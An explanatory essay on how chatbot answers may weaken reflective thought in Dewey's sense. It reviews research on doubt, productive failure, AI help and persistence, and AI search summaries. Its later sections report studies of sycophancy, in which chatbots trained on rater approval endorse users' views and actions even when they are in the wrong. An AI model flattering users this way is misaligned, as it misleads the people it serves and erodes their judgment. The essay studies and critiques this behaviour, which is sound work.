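# How AI answers may weaken reflective thought: lost doubt, confident wording and the feeling of understanding

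## What does reflective thought need, and how might AI answers interfere?

Reflective thought is the deliberate examination of a belief and the reasons for holding it. The term comes from the American philosopher John Dewey (1859–1952). In *How We Think*, a book for teachers, Dewey (1910) argued that reflective thought starts in doubt, and that a good thinker tolerates the doubt for a while instead of accepting the first answer that would end it.

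Generative AI is software that produces new text or other content on request. The most relevant kind here is the chatbot, which runs on a large language model (LLM). Developers train an LLM on large amounts of text to predict what comes next, then train it further to answer users. A chatbot gives a finished answer within seconds, usually in smooth, well-organised prose.

Singh, Taneja, Guan and colleagues (2025) argued in *Protecting Human Cognition in the Age of AI* that AI answers can disrupt the conditions reflection needs. The answers arrive at once, merge many sources into one text, tend to agree with the user and sound confident. Readers may then feel that they understand more than they do. The paper synthesizes other people's research and includes no experiment of its own, so each step of its argument is only as strong as the work it cites.

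### Dewey on thinking and doubt

Dewey distinguishes several senses of "thought", from the loosest to the strictest. In the loosest, a thought is anything that goes through one's head. A narrower sense excludes whatever a person directly sees or hears. It includes imagination, such as a child's made-up story, which may be coherent but which the child is not asking anyone to believe. A still narrower sense covers only beliefs that rest on some kind of evidence. People pick up some of these from tradition, instruction or imitation without examining the grounds, and accept others after looking for the grounds and checking whether they are good enough. Dewey calls only the latter reflective thought, which he defines as the "active, persistent, and careful consideration" of a belief, or of anything that passes for knowledge, in light of its grounds and what would follow from it.

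On this definition, a true belief can still be unreflective. Dewey's example is Columbus, who he says reasoned his way to a round earth while everyone else accepted on trust that it was flat. Rodgers (2002) points out in *Defining Reflection* that Columbus's contemporaries already knew the earth was round, but the distinction doesn't depend on the example. Rodgers also quotes a later passage in which Dewey says that when an unexamined belief happens to be correct, its correctness is an accident as far as the believer is concerned. More accurate chatbots would therefore not be enough to resolve the worry about AI, because a student can accept a correct answer without reflecting on it.

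Reflection starts with an obstacle. Dewey imagines a man in unfamiliar country who comes to a fork in the road. He can pick a branch and trust to luck, or he can search his memory, climb a tree, and try each way for a bit while he looks for signs. Every case of reflection has two parts, a state of perplexity and a search for facts that would confirm or rule out any answer that comes to mind. The perplexity also guides the search. The traveller judges each idea by whether it helps him find the right road, and if he wanted the prettiest road he would look for different things.

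Reflective thought requires enduring doubt, because people search for an answer only while the question is open. Doubt is unpleasant, and any plausible idea will relieve it, so someone who cannot tolerate doubt will stop before searching. Dewey calls the immediate acceptance of a suggestion "uncritical thinking, the minimum of reflection", and says that proper reflection takes "willingness to endure a condition of mental unrest and disturbance". He gives the example of a doctor who sees at a glance the signs of a certain disease. If the doctor accepts that first idea as a conclusion, no inquiry takes place, so a large part of medical skill is holding off that conclusion. Considering rival explanations helps, since each makes it harder to settle on another too soon.

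The revised edition of *How we think* (Dewey, 1933) kept the definition. In a passage that Rodgers reproduces, Dewey says people stop early because of "mental sloth, torpor, impatience to get something settled".

Dewey also divides a complete act of reflection into five steps. In the 1910 text, these are a felt difficulty, its location and definition, a suggested solution, reasoning about what the suggestion implies, and further observation or experiment that leads the thinker to accept or reject the solution. Smith (1999), in *Reflection, learning and education*, explains that the 1933 edition starts instead with the mind's leap towards a solution. Smith complains that describing reflection in phases tempts teachers to follow them as a fixed method, and that Dewey says too little about reflection as dialogue. Rodgers reads Dewey differently on dialogue. Drawing on his *Democracy and Education*,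 she makes community one of the four marks of reflection, because explaining an idea to someone else exposes the gaps in it.

Dewey said that reflection has no cast-iron rules. In his view, taking too much trouble over a question is as foolish as taking too little. Sometimes almost any conclusion that lets people act promptly is better than a late one, while other decisions may have to wait a lifetime. A trained mind can tell these cases apart. This account doesn't imply that every quick answer does harm. Someone who needs a working printer in five minutes loses little by being told which button to press.

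### Five prerequisites and one broken program

Singh and colleagues draw five prerequisites for reflective thought from Dewey's book:

- a state of perplexity, confusion or doubt that prompts inquiry;
- prior experience and knowledge to draw on;
- active, persistent consideration of ideas;
- suspended judgment during further inquiry, with a tolerance for uncertainty;
- the ability to connect and evaluate related ideas.

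One of their examples is a novice programmer looking for help. To fill in the details, suppose a first-year student has written a short program to average three marks, 60, 70 and 80. It should print 70 but prints 43.3.

The perplexity arises without prompting, since an average cannot be lower than every mark. Prior knowledge helps the student resolve it. An average is a sum divided by a count, and 43.3 times three is about 130, which is 60 plus 70, so the program never added the last mark. A student who did not know how averages work would have nothing to reason from, and in Dewey's phrase "confusion remains mere confusion".

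The student shows persistence by continuing after a wrong guess. The student first suspected the division, checked it, found nothing wrong and moved on to the loop, the part of the program that goes through the marks one by one. The loop stops one mark early. The student might be tempted to type in the missing 80 by hand, which would make the program print 70, and stop there. Suspending judgment means first asking whether that fix would work on another set of marks, which it would not.

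The explanation comes from connecting two things the student had learned separately. The programming language numbers positions in a list from zero, so the third mark is at position two. The command that counts through the positions stops just before the number it is given. The student had subtracted one to allow for the zero, but the command had in effect already done so. After seeing this, the student has a fair chance of spotting the same mistake in a quite different program.

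The list's wording is largely faithful to Dewey. The items on perplexity, prior knowledge and suspended judgment closely follow the summary at the end of his first chapter. The item on persistence comes from his definition, though it omits the word "careful" and the reference to grounds. The item on connecting ideas matches a later chapter on how thinkers bind isolated facts into a coherent whole.

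The list presents these five as conditions that must hold before reflection can begin, whereas Dewey treats suspended judgment as part of reflecting and the organisation of scattered facts as its characteristic outcome. The list also omits his final step, the test. This is odd for programming, where testing takes almost no effort. The student can run the program again, just as easily when the correction came from a chatbot. A run that prints 70 tests the correction, but it gives the student very little idea whether he or she has understood the reason for it.

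### Where the answers might get in the way

If the student instead pastes the broken program into a chatbot and asks why it fails, the chatbot returns a corrected line and a paragraph about loops within seconds. Singh and colleagues compare this with searching the web, where a novice would skim several pages, make sense of each, try to apply it to the problem and weigh one approach against another. A novice who uses an LLM may miss that practice. The researchers worry especially about metacognition, which means monitoring and steering one's own thinking, including judging what one knows. The student who notices "I am only guessing that it's the division" is using metacognition, which the researchers say develops through regular practice.

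Their argument from Dewey starts with speed. They concede that the initial perplexity survives, because it is what sent the student to the chatbot. But an immediate, synthesised answer may reduce the number of later moments of cognitive dissonance, a psychologists' term (not Dewey's) for the discomfort of holding conflicting beliefs. In the example, the student suspected the division, found that it was correct, and was surprised enough to look again, whereas a student who is given the corrected line has no such surprise.

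This is plausible, but Singh and colleagues cite nothing for it. The closest support is elsewhere in their paper, where they cite a 2007 article by Alter and colleagues for the claim that difficulty prompts more analytical reasoning. Even if that is right, it doesn't establish whether chatbots remove the difficulty. An answer can also puzzle its reader and lead to a second question.

The next step in the argument is that generative AI tends to align with what users already believe, and so may reinforce their views and weaken the persistent engagement with other viewpoints that reflection needs. For example, if a student asks "what is wrong with my division?", the AI might accept that the division is at fault and rewrite it. This step has the most citations. One is a 2024 experiment by Sharma, Liao and Xiao. Singh and colleagues report that people using an AI search system in that experiment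 spent more time on opinions that matched their own than on opposing ones. Another citation, to Salecha and colleagues, is a study of how LLMs fill in personality questionnaires, not of how people read AI answers. Because the search experiment is about opinions, it is unclear how much of it applies to a bug in a program, where the student can check the answer by running the code.

According to Singh and colleagues, LLM responses tend to be confident and lack explicit signs of uncertainty, which makes them more persuasive and can discourage readers from suspending judgment. Their only source for this claim is a two-page commentary published in *Science* in 2023, which is based on earlier psychology and reports no new experiment on people who read chatbot answers. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches actual accuracy. When a well-calibrated person repeatedly claims to be 90%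 sure, they are right about nine times in ten. A reader's confidence in a machine can also be well or poorly calibrated. Steyvers, a cognitive scientist whose research UC Irvine (2025) described, uses "calibration gap" for the mismatch between LLMs' actual knowledge and what people think they know. He separates it from a "discrimination gap", which concerns how well people and models can tell correct answers from incorrect ones.

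Singh and colleagues say that even when a chatbot explains its answer, people may not process the explanation deeply, and so may miss errors in it. They cite a 2022 study by Gajos and Mamykina on whether people learn incidentally from AI assistance, which came out some months before ChatGPT.

In the last step, readers take in the explanation, but a structured, coherent answer can make them feel they understand it fully when their grasp is only superficial. Psychologists would look to fluency to explain this. Fluency is the ease with which someone reads or processes something, and people often take that ease as a sign that a thing is true or that they have understood it. The student can read the paragraph about loops easily but may still be unable to write the next loop alone. Singh and colleagues say that learners "frequently overestimate their learning from AI tools", but "frequently" is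 a strong word given that they cite one study for it, by Lehmann, Cornelius and Sting.

Prior knowledge is not a separate step in this chain, but it is important elsewhere in the paper. Experts know the terms and structure of their field, so they can ask a chatbot better questions and hand over routine parts of a task with less risk. Singh and colleagues therefore concentrate on novices such as students. They accept that generative AI can both help and hinder thinking, and say they mainly examine how it hinders. Most of their wording is cautious. They write that the technology "can potentially disrupt" the prerequisites and that quick answers "may diminish" later dissonance. They also note that much of the research consists of short studies, and they call for long-term ones, particularly with younger users.

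Dewey assumed that students learn most things from books and teachers, and he wanted them to treat this material as testimony, evidence to use in making their own judgments. He thought it should be something they could not easily find out by looking for themselves, and that it should be offered as a stimulus, without "dogmatic finality". It should also bear on a question that matters to them and connect with what they have already experienced.

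The chatbot's answer to the broken program meets the live-question condition better than most textbooks do, because the student asked the question. It does badly on the first condition, because the student could have found the missing 80 in a minute or two by printing each mark as the loop added it. The remaining conditions depend on how the answer is worded and what the student does with it. Dewey thought the practical problem for teachers was to balance telling so little that nobody starts to reflect against telling "so much as to choke thought". With a chatbot, the student has some control over that balance, and could have asked only for a hint about where to look.

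## Does an immediate answer remove the doubt that keeps inquiry going?

Singh and colleagues worry that an immediate answer leaves people with fewer moments of cognitive dissonance after the initial puzzle. This would harm reflection only if chatbots do remove such moments and the moments make people think. Psychologists have spent decades studying whether discomfort and difficulty make people think, though most of their studies did not involve AI.

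Later in their paper, Singh and colleagues go further and suggest that the speed of AI answers may stop learners from noticing gaps in their understanding in the first place. *Understanding, Protecting, and Augmenting Human Cognition with Generative AI* (2025), a synthesis of a workshop on AI tools for thinking, cites them for the view that polished and agreeable answers may minimise the initial state of doubt. Neither paper reports an experiment on this.

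### Dissonance, perplexity and cognitive conflict

The American psychologist Leon Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance, published in 1957, holds that discomfort can come from holding conflicting beliefs or from acting against a belief, and that people want to relieve it. Finding out the truth is only one way. Suppose the student whose program gives the wrong average thinks of himself as a good programmer. He can relieve the dissonance by finding the bug, by deciding that the exercise is trivial, or by deciding that the teacher explained loops badly. Dissonance researchers have studied the last two responses, which they call trivialisation and denial of responsibility.

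Dewey's perplexity is different because the traveller at the fork in the road doesn't have to hold any inconsistent beliefs. He just doesn't know which way to go. He can end his doubt too early by trusting to luck, but changing his attitude won't make the wrong road lead home.

Learning theorists have a third idea, cognitive conflict. The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget thought that children's understanding develops partly through disequilibrium, which arises when an experience doesn't fit their current ideas. Researchers on conceptual change later applied similar thinking to science lessons. A teacher might ask pupils whether a heavy ball or a light one will land first, and then drop both. The balls land at about the same time, which gives pupils who expected the heavy one to land first a reason to revise their theory of falling.

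Dissonance and cognitive conflict overlap, since Festinger's definition of dissonance is wide enough to include a failed prediction. But when Singh and colleagues write of dissonance, their argument best fits a moment of cognitive conflict, such as the student's surprise that the division was correct. We therefore may not learn much about that moment from evidence about dissonance in general.

Dissonance theory is also less well supported than its fame suggests. For decades its best-known test has been the induced-compliance experiment, in which researchers get people to write in favour of something they oppose. The researchers remind some participants that they are free to refuse and simply instruct the others. According to the theory, people who felt free cannot blame the experimenter for what they wrote, so they should feel more dissonance and relieve it by moving towards the position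 they argued for.

Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024), in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, tested this with 4,898 students at 39 laboratories in 19 countries. They built on a 1983 experiment that had ten people in each condition and found a very large effect, with a Cohen's d of 2.40. Cohen's d is the difference between two group averages, measured in standard deviations, and by convention 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large.

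In most of the laboratories, students spent up to five minutes writing arguments for higher tuition fees, while a control group wrote about other policies that a university committee might consider. Everyone then rated the fee increase on a nine-point scale. Students who were reminded that they could refuse gave it 2.60 on average, and students who were simply told to write gave it 2.66. The difference was negligible (d = −0.03), even though the reminded students reported feeling much freer to decline.

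Writing the arguments did have a small effect. Students who chose to argue for the increase ended up more favourable to it than the control group, who rated it at 2.14 (d = 0.26). They also felt more conflicted while writing. But this discomfort doesn't seem to explain the change in attitude, because the students who felt most conflicted tended to be less favourable to the increase afterwards. Vaidis and colleagues caution that they did not design the study to test the role of emotion. They also consider the simpler explanation that students persuaded themselves by thinking up reasons.

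None of this measured reflection, and the students were writing one-sided arguments, but it does show the risk in assuming that discomfort produces reflection. *Cognitive Dissonance Artificial Intelligence (CD-AI)* (2025) proposes an AI that would sustain contradictions instead of resolving them, and calls dissonance "a powerful driver of reflection". A user might investigate the contradiction, but might also explain it away. Likewise, a chatbot that relieves dissonance may only be preventing rationalisation rather than reflection.

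### Does difficulty make people think harder?

Singh and colleagues cite a 2007 article by Alter and colleagues as evidence that difficulty prompts analytical reasoning. The article is best known for an experiment that varied the font.

Alter and colleagues gave 40 Princeton students the Cognitive Reflection Test, three short puzzles with tempting wrong answers. In one, 5 machines take 5 minutes to make 5 widgets, and students must work out how long 100 machines would take to make 100 widgets. The answer is 5 minutes, because each machine makes one widget in that time, but many people think of 100. Students given the puzzles in a clear font solved an average of 1.90 of the three, and those given a hard-to-read font solved 2.45. The proposed explanation was that readers mistook the strain of reading for a sign that the puzzles were hard, and so thought more carefully.

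None of 16 attempts to replicate the result found a significant benefit from the hard-to-read font. *Disfluent Fonts Don't Help People Solve Math Problems* (Meyer, Frederick and colleagues, 2015) pooled these attempts with the original experiment. Across more than 7,300 people, the average score was 1.43 with the clear font and 1.42 with the hard-to-read one.

Meyer and colleagues also found that the first result depended entirely on the widget puzzle, which 16 of 20 students solved in the hard font and 4 of 20 in the clear one. In a separate sample of 300 Princeton students, half solved it, so the clear-font group in the original experiment had probably done unusually badly by chance.

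Alter and two of his co-authors had suggested that the font helps only people who can solve the puzzles once they think about them. This is reasonable, since extra thought can't help someone who lacks the mathematics. To test it, Meyer and colleagues told participants in two of the experiments that the tempting answers were wrong and let them try again. They then looked at the 2,145 people who could solve all three puzzles with this help. Before the hint, these people had done equally well in either font, with average scores of 2.46 and 2.45. The hard font slowed people slightly, from about 50 seconds to 53, but the extra time could just have gone into reading it.

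Alter and colleagues' other experiments included one on syllogisms, which are short logical arguments. Meyer and colleagues list one successful attempt to repeat the syllogism result and four failures. Sirota, Theodoropoulou and Juanchich (2020), in *Disfluent fonts do not help people to solve math and non-math problems*, later found no benefit from hard-to-read fonts for either kind of problem, whatever people's skill with numbers.

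So the source that Singh and colleagues cite gives their claim little support. But the failure of the font experiments is weak evidence about whether a chatbot's easy answers matter. In *The role of answer fluency and perceptual fluency*, a reply to Alter and his co-authors, Thompson and colleagues distinguish how easily a person can read a problem from how easily an answer comes to mind. A bad font affects the reading, while a chatbot leaves the question as readable as before and makes an answer very easy to get.

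### Struggling before the explanation

Better evidence comes from experiments where the difficulty lies in the subject itself. Manu Kapur, who studies learning, developed a teaching method called productive failure. Students first try to solve a problem that needs a concept they haven't learned yet. Their several attempts usually fall short, and a teacher then uses them to explain the concept. For example, a class might try to devise a way to measure which of two footballers scores more consistently before learning about standard deviation.

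In *When Problem Solving Followed by Instruction Works*, Sinha and Kapur (2021) combined 166 comparisons from 53 studies between students who tried problems before instruction and students who had the instruction first. Trying first led to better learning, with an average effect of 0.36 (95% confidence interval 0.20 to 0.51) on Hedges' g, a measure very similar to Cohen's d. The effect was as large as 0.58 in studies that closely followed the design of productive failure. Kapur was evaluating his own method, which is a reason for some caution, but 53 studies provide much firmer evidence than one experiment with 40 students.

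Sinha told Tech & Learning, in *Study: Productive Failure a Success in Education*, that instruction first works just as well as trying first when students need to learn a procedure, such as calculating a standard deviation. Trying first seems to help when they need to understand why the steps work or use the idea in a new setting. Trying first also did not have the same advantage for second and fifth graders as for older students.

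In these studies, both groups of students eventually get the explanation, but only one group struggles with the problem first. This suggests that, with chatbots, the speed of the reply matters less than when the student asks. If the student with the broken program pastes it in straight away, he gets the explanation before he has tried to fix the program himself. Spending twenty minutes on it before asking would bring him closer to productive failure, especially if he includes his failed attempts so that the chatbot can respond to them.

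The comparison may understate how much learning people lose by asking a chatbot right away. Students in the instruction-first groups still had to solve problems afterwards, whereas someone who copies a corrected line into a program may never solve one. But the meta-analysis covers planned lessons in which a teacher chose a problem worth struggling with. Many of the problems people take to chatbots, such as a missing bracket, teach very little no matter how long someone spends on them.

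*Confusion can be beneficial for learning* (2014), by D'Mello, Graesser and colleagues, tested a theory that contradictions and anomalies put learners into "cognitive disequilibrium", a term close to Piaget's. The theory predicts that the resulting confusion helps only if it is "appropriately induced, regulated, and resolved". In the study, learners discussed scientific reasoning with two animated characters, a tutor and a fellow student, who sometimes contradicted each other, and then had to give their own opinion.

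Each part of that condition matters for AI. A contradiction has no effect on someone who doesn't notice it. Lehman and Graesser report that learners often dismiss contradictions instead of working out which side is right, and they recommend telling learners explicitly that the two alternatives cannot both be correct. The student who finds nothing wrong with the division could likewise dismiss the problem and change something at random.

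Confusion that is never resolved doesn't help learners either. A beginner who has stared at the same loop for an hour may give up. In that case, a chatbot can provide the resolution the theory requires. On this account, relieving confusion is harmful only if the learner hasn't yet done any work on it.

### What happens after ten minutes of AI help?

The experiments discussed so far did not involve chatbots. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) tested whether people who have just had an AI's help do worse, and give up more often, once they have to work alone. They ran three randomised experiments with 1,222 adults in the United States, recruited online.

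In the first experiment, participants worked through 12 fraction problems, from simple ones such as 5/6 − 1/3 to three-step calculations. One group had a sidebar chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-5. The researchers had given it every problem and its solution, so participants could get the answer just by typing "answer?". The control group had no help. The sidebar then disappeared, and both groups did the same three test problems alone. Participants could skip any problem. Their pay was fixed and there was no penalty for a wrong answer, so Liu and colleagues treat skipping as a sign that someone has stopped trying.

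The AI group did better than the control group while it had the chatbot, but worse on the test afterwards. It solved 57% of the test problems and skipped 20%, while the control group solved 74% and skipped 11%.

Liu and colleagues acknowledge a flaw in this experiment. They had excluded anyone who solved fewer than 3 of the first 12 problems, but people in the AI group who were bad at fractions could pass by asking the chatbot. Together with an attention check, the rule removed 43 of 163 people from the control group and only 6 of 191 from the AI group. The AI group therefore probably kept more people who would have struggled anyway.

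The researchers fixed this in the second experiment with a short pretest that everyone took without help. They also gave the control group a sidebar of worked solutions that both groups had already seen, then removed it before the test so that both groups lost some form of help. The gap in correct answers shrank from 17 percentage points to 6 but remained statistically significant, while the gap in skipping was no longer significant.

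The third experiment used reading comprehension. Participants read pairs of short texts and chose how the writer of one would respond to the other. They answered five questions with or without the chatbot and then three alone. The control group's sidebar held general tips on reading. The results of all three experiments on the final unaided problems were:

| Experiment | People analysed | Correct: AI group vs control | Skipped: AI group vs control |
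|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first | 305 | 57% vs 74% (d = −0.45) | 20% vs 11% (d = 0.27) |
| Fractions, second | 585 | 71% vs 77% (d = −0.20) | 10% vs 7% (d = 0.10, not significant) |
| Reading | 168 | 76% vs 89% (d = −0.42) | 8% vs 1% (d = 0.42) |

The evidence that unaided performance dropped is stronger than the evidence that people gave up more. The drop appeared in all three experiments, and in the second it remained when Liu and colleagues looked only at people with a perfect pretest (78% against 85%). The increase in giving up was significant in the flawed first experiment and in the small third one, where hardly anyone in the control group skipped anything, but not in the second, which was the largest.

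The two measures also overlap, because a skipped problem counts as unsolved. In each experiment, extra skipping accounts for roughly half of the gap in correct answers. Skipping isn't a pure measure of motivation, since someone who cannot see how to begin a problem has a good reason to skip it, particularly when a wrong answer earns nothing.

How people used the chatbot seems to matter. At the end of the second experiment, 61% of the AI group said they had mainly asked for answers, 27% said they had asked for hints or clarification, and 12% said they had not used the chatbot. Those who asked for answers solved 65% of the test problems and skipped 13%. Those who asked for hints solved 76% and skipped 5%, about the same as the control group.

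Participants chose for themselves how to use the chatbot, so Liu and colleagues warn that these differences need not be causal. They therefore don't establish that hints are harmless and answers are not. People who had the chatbot but ignored it solved 89% of the problems, compared with 77% in the control group, even though both groups worked without AI. The two groups had similar pretest scores, but the pretest was only three easy fractions, so the people who ignored the chatbot may have been keener in a way that didn't show up in their scores.

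#### Did people come to expect immediate answers?

Liu and colleagues suggest that AI "conditions people to expect immediate answers". They describe two ways that using AI could make people less persistent. People may start to judge their own work against the speed of a chatbot that finishes each task in seconds, which makes ordinary effort feel worse. People who never work without AI may also not learn what they are capable of, and so give up on problems they could have solved.

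The experiments did not test either explanation. The researchers did not ask participants how long they expected a problem to take, how hard it felt or how confident they were, and they did not vary how quickly the chatbot replied. Making some participants wait a minute for each answer would test more directly whether immediacy matters.

Simpler explanations also fit the results. The control group had more practice, since it had worked out every earlier problem unaided. In both fraction experiments, one of the three test problems was an exact repeat of an earlier one, which would favour people who had worked it out the first time. People in the AI group may also have resented losing a tool that did the work for them. The second experiment only partly controls for this, because taking away a panel of worked examples is a much smaller loss.

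The two groups also received different instructions. In the second and third experiments, the researchers encouraged the control group to take its time, and in the second they also encouraged it to use pen and paper. They encouraged the AI group to use the chatbot and said nothing to it about taking its time. This difference alone could have made the control group more persistent.

Liu and colleagues tested people immediately after removing the chatbot, so nobody knows how long the effect lasts. They acknowledge this, and note that their chatbot was as helpful as possible, unlike one that asks questions back. Their tasks also don't closely match the inquiry Dewey described. A person who skips a fraction problem has stopped persisting, but may never have been perplexed, because fractions have a known method. The reading questions are a closer match, since they require people to weigh one argument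 against another.

Even so, these are the most direct experiments on this step of the argument. They make it plausible that getting answers from a chatbot leaves people less able, for a few minutes afterwards, to carry on alone, but they don't show that this happens because the chatbot removed their doubt.

### When the answer itself causes doubt

A chatbot's reply can also create a new problem. Ammari, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *From Retrieval to Synthesis*, studied a year of ChatGPT histories from 36 undergraduates at an American university, containing 10,536 messages. The histories show what students typed, whereas surveys depend on what students remember and are willing to admit.

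Ammari and colleagues found that when a reply was wrong or unhelpful, students worked out what had gone wrong, rephrased the question, supplied missing context or started again. The researchers call this skill "repair literacy". They borrow an older idea from research on information seeking, that people who meet a gap in their understanding have to build a bridge across it; a bad reply opens a new gap.

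The researchers sort what students did into five patterns of use. In the "workhorse" pattern, the chatbot produces finished material so that the student can skip the search, which is close to what Singh and colleagues fear. In a second pattern, students check and repair the chatbot's output, and in a third they work out how far to trust it. In a fourth, called "metacognitive processing", they explain things to the chatbot to test their own understanding. In the fifth, they treat it more like a companion. The same student could move between all five within a semester.

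This is good evidence that an immediate answer doesn't always end inquiry, but it can't show how often an answer does. The study had no comparison group working without AI, and it did not test whether students who repaired bad answers learned more. The students had volunteered after seeing flyers about research on ChatGPT use, so they may have been more interested in the tool than most students. Two researchers developed the coding scheme by hand on 1,882 messages, and GPT-4o then labelled the full set. Its labels agreed well with human judgments in the samples the team checked.

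A student can also question a chatbot without thinking about the subject. Suppose the student runs the corrected program and it still prints 43.3. He might read the loop again to see what the chatbot missed, which would be inquiry in Dewey's sense. Or he might type "still wrong", paste in the next version, and repeat until the program prints 70. Either way, the chat history would show a student who refused to accept a bad answer, although in the second case the chatbot would have done nearly all the searching.

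The study's results may also depend on how often chatbots fail. Ammari and colleagues labelled the conversations with GPT-4o in July 2024, so the conversations come from a time when models made many more mistakes than they do now. Those mistakes gave students a reason to doubt and something to repair, which they don't have when a corrected program works the first time.

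## What is lost when many sources become one answer that agrees with the user?

Even an answer with no obvious mistake may hide disagreement about the subject. In Dewey's example, a doctor avoids a hasty diagnosis by keeping rival explanations in mind, but readers can't do this with explanations they have never heard of.

A gardener searching the web for how to prepare soil for vegetables might read on one site that it should be dug over every spring, and on another that digging damages the soil and compost belongs on top. The gardener then has to choose between them or find out why they differ. A chatbot that draws on both sites may recommend loosening the soil and adding compost, which reads like settled advice because the disagreement has been left out.

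A chatbot can also hide disagreement among sources by agreeing with the user. If a gardener writes "I'm going to dig over the whole plot, is that sensible?", the chatbot may say yes and list the benefits of digging. Researchers call this tendency to agree with users, or to flatter them, sycophancy.

### Learning from a summary instead of links

Singh and colleagues warn that AI search may turn people who used to seek out and check sources into passive consumers of "potentially one-sided views". *Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search* (Melumad and Yun, 2025) describes the largest set of experiments on this passivity, seven in all, with 10,462 participants. In most of them, people learned about a topic from either an LLM or ordinary web links and then wrote advice on it for a friend.

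In the first experiment, 1,104 participants used Google or ChatGPT to learn how to plant a vegetable garden. Hedrih (2026) writes in *Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search* that, across the experiments, people who learned from LLM summaries spent less time learning, reported learning fewer new things and put less thought into their advice. Their texts were also shorter and more alike.

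To test whether ChatGPT had simply shown people less varied information than Google, Melumad and Yun gave 1,979 people the same facts, either as linked websites or as a single summary. In another experiment, everyone used Google, but some saw ordinary results and others saw an AI Overview, the summary that Google places above its links. Melumad explains in *Learning With AI Falls Short Compared to Old-Fashioned Web Search* that the loss persisted in both experiments.

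Price (2025) reports in *New PNAS Nexus Journal Article AI Produces Shallower Knowledge Than Web Search* that 1,501 people rated the advice without knowing where it came from. They found the advice based on LLM searches less helpful, less informative and less trustworthy, and were less willing to follow it.

Adding links to the summary didn't help. Science News Explores' *Chatbots may make learning feel easy* describes an experiment with about 800 people and a version of ChatGPT that linked to its sources. Only about one in four clicked on any of the links.

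These experiments are good evidence that the form of the answer matters as well as its content. But they are weaker evidence about depth of knowledge than the word "shallower" suggests. Melumad and Yun judged depth from what participants said they had learned, the advice they wrote and other people's ratings of that advice. Advice depends on effort as well as knowledge, and someone who knows a lot about soil may still write only two lines for a fixed fee. Participants also spent less time on the summaries, which may explain part of the loss. The differences could also be small despite the consistent results, because an experiment with 1,979 people in two equal groups can reliably detect a difference of about an eighth of a standard deviation.

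The people who read summaries felt that they had learned less, which fits poorly with Singh and colleagues' claim that AI answers leave people feeling that they understand more than they do.

Gardening and healthy living also don't test whether a summary hides a disagreement. Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025) came closer to testing this in *AI summaries in online search influence users’ attitudes*. They showed 2,004 people mock search results pages, some with an AI summary that stressed either the benefits or the harms of the topic. The summaries shifted people's attitudes towards the side they stressed, even though the other results were on the same page.

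A summary can still be broad. In *Research Paper Preprint Characterizing Web Search in the Age of Generative AI*, Price (2025) also describes a comparison of Google's traditional search with four generative search engines from Google and OpenAI. Most of the generative engines drew on a wider range of sources than traditional search did. A searcher who clicks only on the first familiar site may meet fewer views than someone who reads a balanced summary, but the reader of the summary misses out on comparing the sources.

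We don't know how much people would compare sources if they didn't get a single AI answer. UCLA Anderson Review's *Large Language Models Are Pushing the Web Toward Zero Clicks* cites an estimate that as many as 68% of American Google searches in early 2026 ended without a click through to a public website. Many of those searches were probably for a fact or a phone number. *Beyond Search*, a study of people's browsing by Gholami, Firullo and colleagues (2026), found that LLM use was associated with individuals exploring the web more. That association may exist because curious people do more of both, but it doesn't suggest that a summary usually ends the search.

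### How training on approval encourages agreement

After a model has learned to predict text, developers usually train it further on people's preferences. Raters compare two answers to the same question and mark the better one. The developers train a second model to predict these choices, then adjust the chatbot so that its answers score well with that model. If raters even slightly prefer answers that agree with them, the chatbot learns to agree as well as to be clear and helpful.

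*Talking to Ourselves Through a Smart Mirror*, a 2026 review, argues that an LLM works like a flattering mirror. People ask leading questions, and the model returns their assumptions in a form that looks like independent confirmation. The review's claim that training aims at user satisfaction rather than accuracy is too strong, because raters also mark down errors they notice, and developers train models on problems with checkable answers. Unwarranted agreement is most likely to go uncorrected where raters cannot easily tell whether the user is right.

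Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* that 11 AI models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. Some of the test cases came from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they behaved badly. When the forum's readers agreed that the writer was in the wrong, the models still endorsed the writer's actions 51% of the time.

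The economists Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) made a broader comparison in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*. They wrote opening messages about 30 decisions, such as how much of $3 to share with a stranger, and gave each message two versions that leaned in opposite directions. They sent these to 102 models from 17 companies and counted the arguments in the replies for and against the user's leaning. Models were typically sycophantic by this measure, but newer models were no more sycophantic than older ones.

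### One-sided questions

People can also get one-sided answers by asking one-sided questions. Sharma, Liao and Xiao studied this in *Generative Echo Chamber?* (2024), the experiment that Singh and colleagues cite. They asked 115 Americans to research a controversial topic, such as whether to forgive student debt, and write a short essay. A third used a web search system and the rest used a chatbot, with or without references. All three systems drew on the same balanced set of 47 documents, and the researchers instructed the chatbot to stay neutral. The chatbot used GPT-4, so the experiment is now mostly of historical interest as a test of chatbots.

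They then classified every query by whether it favoured the participant's existing view. For a supporter of student debt forgiveness, "What are the benefits of forgiving student debt?" would count as consistent. The score is the percentage of consistent queries minus the percentage of inconsistent ones, so zero means equal shares of each.

In a second experiment, the researchers gave 148 new people a chatbot that either shared or opposed their opinion, and compared them with the chatbot users from the first experiment.

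| Search system | One-sidedness of queries | One-sidedness of essays | Extra agreement with the like-minded article |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 1% | 35% | 0.80 |
| Neutral chatbot | 15% | 35% | 1.79 |
| Neutral chatbot with references | 16% | 35% | 1.89 |
| Chatbot that shares the user's view | 43% | 52% | 2.44 |
| Chatbot that opposes the user's view | 12% | 16% | 1.51 |

After writing, everyone read two new articles. The last column shows, on a five-point scale, how much more people agreed with the article on their side.

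With the neutral chatbot, people asked more one-sided questions than with web search, but their essays were no more one-sided and their opinions did not change. The difference in questions was also small in absolute terms. People made three or four queries each, so a score of 15% amounts to about half a query per person. The chatbot's balanced answers seem to have offset the slant in the questions.

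The chatbot that shared people's views had a larger effect on their queries. One participant wrote, "Yeah, give me that information please", and asked for arguments in favour of sanctuary cities. The essays also became more one-sided, although the difference from the neutral chatbot fell just short of statistical significance. The chatbot that opposed people's views made their essays more balanced, but they asked almost as many one-sided questions as before.

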